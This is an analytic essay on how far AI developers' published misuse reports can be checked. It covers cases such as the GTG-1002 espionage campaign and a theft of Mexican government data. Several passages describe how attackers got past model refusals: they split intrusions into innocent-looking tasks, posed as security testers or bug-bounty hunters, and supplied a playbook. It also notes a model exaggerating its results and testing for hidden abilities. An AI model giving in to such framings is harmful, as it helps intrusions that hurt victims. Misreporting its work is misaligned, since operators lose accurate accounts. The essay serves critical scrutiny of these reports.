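# How far to trust AI developers' own accounts of disrupted misuse and working safeguards

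## What do AI developers publish about misuse they stopped and safeguards that worked?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for the public and other businesses. Some customers use the models to write scam messages, run fake social media accounts or break into computer networks. The companies forbid this and employ investigators to find it. They also build safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, automated filters, monitoring and account bans. Outsiders can seldom see the records that would show how much misuse happens or how well the safeguards work, so they depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

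AI developers report stopped misuse and working safeguards in two forms, threat reports and safety results. In a threat report, a developer describes misuse of its models that it detected and acted against, usually in a series of case studies. A safety result is a developer's claim that a test or measurement shows its model is safe or its safeguard is effective. Developers put most safety results in system cards, which they publish with new models, and in risk reports, where they argue from evidence about how much danger their models pose.

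The system card for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 covers tests by several outside groups, according to OpenAI's response to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades nine developers on safety. Apollo Research checked whether the model hides its abilities during testing, the nonprofit SecureBio and a US government centre tested its knowledge of biology, and others tried to break its defences against cyber misuse. OpenAI also told the institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and that outside testers need its approval to publish results from before release.

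### From a prompt to a published case

More people handle a threat report than handle a system card, though nearly all of them work for the developer. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates the process. A customer, whom Anthropic links to a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed mainly at Malaysia. The service used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests, once after identifying a document as political defamation. The customer negotiated milder wording and continued building the service.

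Anthropic found the account through what it calls internal detections. Planning a campaign, choosing targets and drafting posts all produce signals, and the company trains automated systems to detect them. The company alone decides which signals the systems look for and how strong a signal must be before a person reviews it. Misuse whose signals are too weak to meet that threshold never becomes a case unless someone outside the company reports it.

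An investigator must then judge whether the flagged activity is abuse, and the prompts may not be enough to tell. In a Kenyan case from the same report, one person had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same workflow to advertise retail brands. The investigator also looks for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file fingerprints and internet addresses that others can search for in their own systems. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic used these to map the whole operation. Finally, the investigator judges who was behind the activity, a step called attribution. The developer decides how much work each flag deserves, when the evidence is good enough to name someone, and how confident to sound.

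Anthropic acknowledges that it can watch operators build an influence operation but loses sight of the material once they post it elsewhere. It then relies on open sources and data from other companies. In the Istanbul case, the operators' own dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

The developer then bans the account, which it can do without anyone's approval, and chooses whom to tell. Anthropic, for example, shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

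The developer then decides whether to publish the case, and if so when, in how much detail and with which indicators. Anthropic says the cases in this report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. They show what people have managed to do with Claude. Judging how common any of it is would require the total number of cases from which Anthropic chose these. Anthropic has separately analysed a broader sample of one kind of misuse, covering 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. That sample, too, includes only misuse that Anthropic caught.

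Some cases start with a tip from outside the company. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform, and a case about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The tipster knows there was something to find and would notice if the developer said nothing, but still can't see the conversations with the model.

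### The series since 2024

OpenAI, working with Microsoft, published the first of these reports in February 2024, on hackers affiliated with states. It published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that May. OpenAI was already making claims about harm as well as detection, stating in the subtitle that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audience. The company described ten cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June 2025. A second *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, put the total since the start of the series at more than 40 networks.

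Google's threat intelligence group began publishing similar reports in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. It updated that analysis in three reports titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The May 2026 report draws on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps companies after a break-in. Google can therefore sometimes see an attack from the victim's side, which a developer with only its own chat logs cannot do.

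Anthropic's series began in March 2025, with further reports in August and November. The November report described an espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the work autonomously. The September 2026 report is far larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates it to 10 September and calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse so far. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). The influence section has nine cases, with operators ranging from Russian state media to a single person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts.

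OpenAI went the other way in 2026, towards shorter and more frequent publications. It announced its February report in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The report itself, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight entries: three on scams, one on "virtual targeting" and four on covert influence operations. After that the instalments shrank:

- In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two clusters of accounts, likely from China.
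- In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) dealt with one scam network in Cambodia.
- In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.
- In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank.

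A developer may have a stake in the subject of a case as well as in its own reputation. One of the two clusters in the June report produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and OpenAI depends on such data centres. OpenAI may have judged the operation correctly, but publishing it still helped the company's side of a current political argument.

Several large developers publish little or nothing about misuse they have stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found that Meta reported regularly on influence operations on its social networks but had no misuse reports for its frontier AI models. Elon Musk's xAI had published none and had not said whether it would. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute listed no public threat reports, only national rules that require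 them to report misuse to the authorities.

Developers also publish safety results unevenly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on standard capability tests, but reporting on responsible-AI tests remains sparse. The gap is wider for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing and buying on a user's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that a team examined 30 leading agents and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four. Readers know more about the failings of companies that write about them, which doesn't mean that companies that publish less have less misuse.

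### Six claims in one case study

A published case usually makes six claims, though it reads as a single story in which criminals used the model and the company caught and removed them. Evidence that supports one claim may do little to support the next. OpenAI's Cambodian case from July 2026 is short enough to examine claim by claim.

1. The event happened. OpenAI states that a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts supported investment, romance and gambling scams, and that some users posed as police to collect invented fines. It reproduces several of the images involved, including a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. The lead came from WhatsApp, so a second company had seen some sign of trouble.

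2. A particular actor did it. OpenAI judges that the network "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" working in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. It names no person or organisation.

3. The model helped, by some amount. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to targets, write promotional material and keep up with office work, down to records of staff debts and fines. OpenAI does not estimate the uplift, meaning how much more the scammers achieved with the model than they would have without it. The list of uses shows that they found ChatGPT convenient. Romance fraud flourished long before chatbots, and they might have earned nearly as much with an ordinary translation program.

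4. The developer stopped it. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed indicators to industry partners and authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. The title promises the disruption of a criminal operation; the text supports the removal of that operation from ChatGPT. OpenAI does not claim that the scams ended. It adds that total losses are unknown and that it could not verify the scammers' talk of victims losing thousands of dollars.

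5. The safeguards worked. OpenAI never quite asserts this, though a reader could easily come away believing it. The bans took effect. But the investigation started with an outside tip, and by then the model had already translated messages and produced images for the schemes. Nothing in the case is evidence that refusal training or automated filters did their job.

6. A trend exists. OpenAI concludes that the case "reinforces two trends": scam networks run many kinds of fraud at once, and the lines between online fraud, organised crime and human trafficking are blurred. One network cannot establish either. The support would have to come from OpenAI's other investigations, which it mentions without giving figures.

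Developers sometimes acknowledge that banning an account did not stop the misuse. Anthropic's September report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but said the ban had not affected the platform, which was already running on local models. If the report is right, the misuse was serious and the ban came too late to prevent it.

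The claim that safeguards worked is the easiest one to make without readers noticing. In the cyber section of the same report, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and adds in the same sentence that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain why Anthropic found none, but it could also have found none because attackers had little access to those models or used them in ways its detection missed.

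Uplift is hard to establish from case studies because nobody sees how the same attacker would have fared without the model. The direct method is a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. Developers instead offer their investigators' judgements, which can differ. In October 2025 OpenAI judged that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and lone individuals. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, since Anthropic agrees that the attack techniques are familiar, and models improved a good deal in the eleven months between.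 Each company was also generalising from cases that its own staff had found and picked.

CyberScoop opened its article on Anthropic's report with the generalisation that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, before turning to the areas of misuse that the report covers.

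## How much of a published misuse case can an outsider check?

Security researchers began criticising Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) the day after it appeared, mainly because it contained almost nothing they could check. The report describes a campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out what it was doing and banning its accounts.

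The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. After that it collected passwords, moved through the network, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented the attack so that other operators could take over.

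### The evidence for GTG-1002

Anthropic says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and that its investigators validated "a handful" of successful intrusions. It names no victim and doesn't explain how it validated the intrusions. The method matters because Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as critical discoveries, so a transcript in which Claude reports a break-in is weak evidence that one took place. Anthropic notified affected organisations and may have confirmed the intrusions with them, but it doesn't say that it did.

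The report's most striking figure is Claude's share of the tactical work, which Anthropic puts at 80 to 90%. Anthropic bases this on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. No person types that fast, so software was clearly driving much of the activity. But speed alone doesn't give a percentage, and Anthropic never says what it counted. It describes the figure as a share of tactical operations in one place and puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" in another. In its worked example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Counting requests, tasks or decisions instead of time could give different answers.

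The percentage also seems to leave out the most laborious part. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework, which was the hardest step. As an estimate of uplift, he said work of this kind would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but he did not explain how he reached that number.

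In the report, Anthropic simply asserts that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The Stack quotes the company as having "high confidence" in that judgement. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and went quiet on a Chinese holiday, and that there were other reasons he could not disclose. An attacker could fake office hours, and plenty of people in China who don't work for the state keep them too. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

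Anthropic also writes that the campaign "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", though it acknowledges in the same sentence that it can see only how people use Claude.

### The dispute over the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were off-the-shelf and already detectable. The Stack quotes another specialist, writing as djnn, who said such reports normally include domains linked to the attack, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a list of their techniques. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, about another apparently China-linked group using language models. Volexity included indicators and explained its reasoning, citing nonsensical decisions and the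 tempo and variety of the group's campaigns. It conceded that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the techniques. It says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the new element was how the group combined them. But ordinary scripts can automate such tools too, so it is hard to judge how much the model added. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. She also pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had actually accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

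The report's technical account is plausible because researchers at New York University had already used ChatGPT in a similar framework to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic also volunteered that Claude fabricated results, and that the attackers fooled Claude for long enough to launch their campaign. These admissions are more believable than boasts because they go against Anthropic's interest.

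How much these admissions hurt Anthropic depends on what the company wants. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. If he was right, an alarming story about Claude helps the company, and admitting that Claude took part does it little harm. LeCun worked for a competitor that released open models, so he too had an interest in the dispute. His objection applies less to the admission about fabricated results, because that admission makes the attack less frightening.

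Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. Naming a victim can embarrass it and attract other attackers, and publishing an intruder's internet addresses gives the intruder reason to abandon them while the authorities are still investigating. These risks don't account for why Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the 80 to 90% figure, which it could have done without exposing anyone.

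### Repetition and confirmation

Three Republican chairmen cited Anthropic's findings when they asked the companies to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), published on 26 November. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, members focused on Anthropic's report at the hearing on 17 December, where Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told them about the attacks.

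The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that security teams use as a reference. The entry cites the same source for every technique, and the techniques closely follow Anthropic's examples. Someone who came across GTG-1002 in a congressional hearing, a news story and ATT&CK might count three confirmations, but all three are based on Anthropic's account.

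The claims also grew as people repeated them. CyberScoop said at the start of its article that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, published by the security training organisation SANS, referred to "approximately 30 US targets", although Anthropic had placed them in multiple countries.

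Later attributions were more cautious. MITRE ATT&CK describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than what it wrote in November. That may be loose drafting, as the company announced no change of view. CyberScoop, The Stack and MITRE cite no victim or government investigation that confirms or refutes the campaign.

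### Indicators in the September 2026 report

By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing indicators for many of its cases. For a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, it lists several domains, an internet address, a server on Google's cloud and the package names of two apps. A researcher could look up the domains' registration records or search for the apps in archived store listings to establish that the apps existed, and perhaps who ran them. These checks would not confirm that Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users over two weeks, which Anthropic knows from its own logs.

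The same limit applies when Anthropic matches published text to Claude's output. Anthropic reports that a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, was identical to something Claude had written, and it gives an archived copy of the post. Anyone can read the post, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that Claude wrote the same text.

Some of the indicator lists contain nothing a security team could search its network for. For a China-based operation against religious groups, Anthropic lists the state priorities the work served, the categories of people targeted and the vocabulary of Chinese state security. These may help another AI company recognise similar prompts.

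Part of Anthropic's report had some government support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory the same week accusing Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. But the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers, in which case the advisory is weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

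### Three cases with outside corroboration

The best-supported case involves a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted travellers connected with Ukraine by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and changing their DNS records, which direct devices to the right server. Guests who connected reached the operator's servers instead, which showed them fake prompts meant to trick them into installing malware.

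Microsoft (2026) had described this method on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft attributed the campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard and published twelve indicators (four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints), each with the date it first appeared. The two accounts also agree on small details. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that registered itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Both describe a tool that froze security updates on victims' machines. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers got into the Wi-Fi networks but suspected a service that many venues shared. This fits Anthropic's later statement that the attackers had compromised the hotels' suppliers.

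The agreement would count for more if the companies had worked separately. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration and support during the investigation, so some of the matching details may have passed from one company to another. Microsoft gives its own grounds for the attribution, including technical similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard sub-group, the same method of extracting email, and similar victims. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting and that the operator's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It doesn't say whether it reached that conclusion before seeing Microsoft's.

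A third firm, ReliaQuest, was the first to publish, on 23 July. *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) summarises its finding that attackers had taken over Wi-Fi gateways at hotels and conference centres and were sending guests to fake Microsoft login pages. CyberInsider's *Hackers use DNS poisoning on hotel Wi-Fi to steal Microsoft 365 accounts* shows that ReliaQuest listed the same four domains that Microsoft published eight days later. ReliaQuest noticed similarities to an operation by APT28, a different Russian group, but found too many differences for a direct attribution. Its report therefore supports the claim that the attacks happened but leaves open who was behind them.

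The model's role is harder to confirm. Microsoft observed the attackers using AI for "a significant portion" of the operations, and thought the detailed comments in one script might be a sign of AI-written code. Microsoft doesn't say which company's model they used or how much difference it made.

Microsoft's report also doesn't cover everything in Anthropic's case. Anthropic says the same operator stole a software development kit for a drone vision system, took over WhatsApp accounts and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Those claims still rest on Anthropic's account. The press again overstated the case. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the operator's plans or reconnaissance.

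In the surveillance case, the outside evidence predates the operation. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. It concluded that the account belonged to the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or was operated on its behalf. Rueckert (2023) had already exposed S2T in *When your "friends" spy on you*, written for the journalism network Forbidden Stories. His main source was a 93-page brochure from a leak of more than 500,000 Colombian military documents. The brochure advertised networks of fake accounts, tools for installing malware remotely and a way to find targets by starting from a "database of known activists". S2T did not respond to his questions.

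The brochure clearly wasn't written to support Anthropic's account. It shows that S2T existed and offered this kind of product, which makes the attribution plausible, but it can't show who opened a Claude account in 2026. Anthropic says its findings "independently corroborate" the investigation because the capabilities in the brochure closely match what it saw. But Rueckert also describes other companies that sell surveillance of social media, and Meta had found a common sequence across the industry, from silently collecting information to contacting targets and then hacking them. What Anthropic saw might therefore have matched a competitor's brochure too.

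The strength of the match as evidence also depends on what Anthropic found first. If the account's own activity revealed the name S2T and the investigators then found the article, the resemblance was a test of their conclusion. If the article led them to S2T, the resemblance is only their reason for naming the company. Anthropic doesn't say which happened. It caught the project at the pilot stage and could not confirm the later stages that Forbidden Stories had described. It prints some of the fake account names but says it does not believe anyone used them operationally, so outsiders have little chance of finding traces of them.

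In the Kenyan case, Anthropic had a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender. OpenAI can see its own logs, so the tip could in principle be strong support for Anthropic's account. However, Anthropic gives it half a sentence and doesn't say whether OpenAI had seen the same person, the same posts or only a similar pattern. Anthropic also used the tip to decide where to look. The tip is good evidence that something suspicious was going on in Kenya, but weaker evidence that Anthropic interpreted what it found correctly. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its Central African case, where it says the journalists who tipped it off had "independently confirmed" the identities of those involved.

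Outsiders can search for the Kenyan posts because Anthropic gives two hashtags, both used to praise the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, after he stopped a rise in electricity prices. A researcher could collect the posts and look for groups of accounts publishing similar text at the same time. That might show coordination, but paid influencers working from a shared list of talking points would produce much the same pattern without AI. Anthropic says such payments are common in Kenya. It does not know who was behind the operation, yet it states that the posts failed to reach or influence any real people, which would be hard to establish even with X's internal data.

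### The biology cases

Outsiders can check almost nothing in the report's five biology cases. Anthropic says it is withholding the research institutions, countries, specific biological agents and research techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not assert they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It gives no separate reason for leaving out the agents and techniques, but a detailed description could help someone copy the work. It still names the viruses in three cases (chikungunya, H5 bird flu and the orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox), but leaves out the strains, mutations and methods.

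The company discloses much more about hackers. In the cyber section, it gives several operators' aliases, says that two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and names the security company where one of them was interviewing for a job.

Withheld details matter more in the biology cases because it is unclear whether they are misuse at all. In the first, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can lead to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic leaned towards the more worrying interpretation partly because the work was due to take place at a military research institute. A virologist would need to read the application and know which institute it was to test that judgement. In the espionage case, an outsider can tell that breaking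 into a victim's network was wrong without knowing who the victim was.

Anthropic also claims that its safeguards limited the harm in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weaker models. Anthropic concludes that the filters on its stronger models pushed the researcher towards these two. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't describe any blocked attempts on a stronger model in this case. The researcher may have preferred the weaker models because they were cheaper or easier to access. Anthropic also judges that Claude gave only limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, but it has published no transcripts to support this.

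Other parts of the section are less flattering to Anthropic. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. In the final two cases, on venoms and toxins, the filter let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. These admissions deserve some weight, but they are not purely against Anthropic's interest, because they support its proposed remedy of offering advanced biology only to vetted users and retaining enough data to spot misuse.

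A few outsiders have had more information. Anthropic shared its findings in the chikungunya case with government authorities and with other AI companies whose models the platform had used, but it doesn't report whether they agreed with its interpretation. Anthropic also says a 30-day sweep found roughly 35 research efforts linked to "adversarial state institutions", most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many were worrying, so the sweep can't show whether dangerous research is becoming more common.

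A published case usually makes six claims. For each of these cases, the table shows which of the six an outsider could check using only public material.

| Claim | GTG-1002 | Russian hotel Wi-Fi operation | S2T surveillance platform | Kenyan network | Five biology cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | No: no victims or indicators published | Yes for the hotel attacks; no for most of the other thefts | No: caught at the pilot stage | Partly: the posts were public | No |
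| A particular actor did it | No: key evidence withheld | Partly: Microsoft agrees and gives reasons, but worked with Anthropic | Partly: the company is real, its link to the account unproven | No: actor unidentified | No: identities withheld |
| The model helped, by some amount | No: percentage unexplained | Partly: Microsoft saw AI use, but not how much it helped | No | No | No |
| The developer stopped it | No | Partly: others can watch for further attacks, but can't see the bans | No | Partly: others can watch for similar posts | No |
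| The safeguards worked | No | No | No | No | No |
| A trend exists | Not from this case | Not from this case | Partly: Rueckert documents the industry, but not its use of Claude | Not from this case | No: sweep gives no comparison over time |

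## Which cases are missing, and why would a developer leave them out?

Threat reports include only the cases that developers choose to publish. Two serious cases from 2025 and 2026 became public in other ways. A security start-up learned of one from records the attacker had left exposed online, and the Wall Street Journal learned of the other from people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI.

### The theft of Mexican government data

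An unknown attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government networks between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates the first public account, a blog post by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, to 24 February. According to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data from the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state and local bodies. The stolen data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure can't be a count of living taxpayers. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, says the records cover both individuals and entities.

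Gambit's researchers came across the material, which included long conversations with Claude, while testing new ways to watch hackers online. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a fuller version of the Bloomberg story, reports that the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. When the attacker asked Claude to delete logs and command history, Claude objected that honest bug hunters document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its refusals. Live Science reports that the whole process took 40 minutes, though Claude continued to refuse some requests throughout the campaign.

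Gambit waited until 10 April to publish its full technical report, to give the affected bodies time to respond. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists the main figures. Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions on the victims' systems. It estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands. Gambit at least said that it was counting remote commands, while Anthropic never explained what its 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002 measured. The attacker also built a program that sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 intelligence reports.

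Neither developer said publicly when it first noticed the attacker. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI thanked Gambit for getting in touch and said that it had identified attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Neither statement gave a date for the bans. *AI in the Breach*, by the security firm Dragos, says Gambit recovered the material in late February, after the campaign had ended. If Anthropic acted only on what Gambit told it, the bans came after the theft.

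OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with 2,597 intelligence reports. Its models may have refused requests openly about hacking but processed stolen server data, a task that looked like ordinary office work. If so, the statement is accurate but leaves out most of what the attacker used the models for.

Several of the alleged victims disputed the breach. The tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of one. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems and said the attack had affected only federal networks, which contradicts both Gambit and the federal agencies. Monterrey's water utility told Bloomberg it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but Dragos dates the break-in there to January 2026, so both could be right. Valverde reports that Mexico's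 anticorruption ministry opened inquiries into whether the data came from an outside attack or from insiders misusing their credentials.

Public bodies have an obvious motive to deny losing people's tax records. Their failure to find anything is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that this operation and several other AI-assisted ones all came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. If the AI company also misses an attack, outsiders may discover it only when the attacker is careless, so the cases they find that are missing from developers' accounts probably involve unusually careless attackers.

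Gambit had a commercial interest in the story too, since a security start-up benefits from a frightening first discovery. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which carries an earlier version of Bloomberg's text, notes that Gambit released its research as it announced that it was coming out of stealth with $61 million in funding. Some details of Gambit's account changed. In February it said the activity lasted roughly a month, and in April it said the campaign had run until mid-February. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gave the victims as ten government agencies and a financial institution, while the April report listed nine government organisations. Such changes are normal while an investigation continues, but the February version got much of the press coverage.

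Dragos provides the best support for Gambit's account. It examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion, mostly AI-written attack scripts, and confirmed a significant compromise of the utility's office network. Claude had also found a route towards the industrial control systems and tried many passwords on it, without success. Dragos stressed that Claude had contributed speed rather than new techniques, a less dramatic account than it could have given. However, Dragos joined the investigation at Gambit's request, and it sells security for industrial systems.

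The theft falls within the period of Anthropic's September 2026 report, but the cyber section doesn't mention it. In April, VPN Central's writer had looked for a public post about the case on both developers' websites and found none. Anthropic says the section presents only "some" of the operations it disrupted, but it also describes these cases as the most notable it has identified, and a theft from nine government bodies would seem to qualify. Discovery by outsiders can't fully explain the omission, because the report includes other cases that began with outside tips. Anthropic also discloses some of its failures. Perhaps it thought the case was already well known, or Mexican investigators asked it not to comment. It may also have preferred not to revisit an attack that another company had exposed.

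### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence on the shooter's ChatGPT account. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its threshold for contacting police. It banned the account but did not tell police about it until after the shooting.

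OpenAI then disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for catching returning users had missed the account, which OpenAI found only after police released the shooter's name. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company said it would have reported the first account under its new rules, which no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider a referral. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, so nobody can be sure that a report from OpenAI would have prevented the killings.

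Nobody should have expected this account to appear in a threat report. In June 2025 the user was a private individual whom OpenAI had not judged an imminent danger, and publishing the conversations would have been a serious breach of privacy. OpenAI's reports also deal mainly with organised scams, hacking and propaganda, so the case would not have suited the format.

But OpenAI could have told the public more about such decisions without identifying anyone. In August 2025 it explained that human reviewers look at conversations about harming others and may refer imminent threats to police. It did not say how many users had fallen just short of the threshold for referral, or that employees had recently disagreed about one of them.

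### Why readers can't simply treat silence as guilt

In theory, a company should find it hard to hide bad news by saying nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that sceptical customers can force sellers to reveal what they know. Suppose, for example, that each developer has a score from 1 to 5 for how well it handles misuse, with all five scores equally common. A developer wants readers to think as highly of it as possible, and it can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't lie.

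1. If every developer stays silent, readers assume an average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that by publishing, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Developers with a 3 therefore publish as well.
3. Only developers with a 1 or a 2 remain silent, and their average is 1.5. Those with a 2 publish.
4. Readers can now be sure that any developer still saying nothing has a 1.

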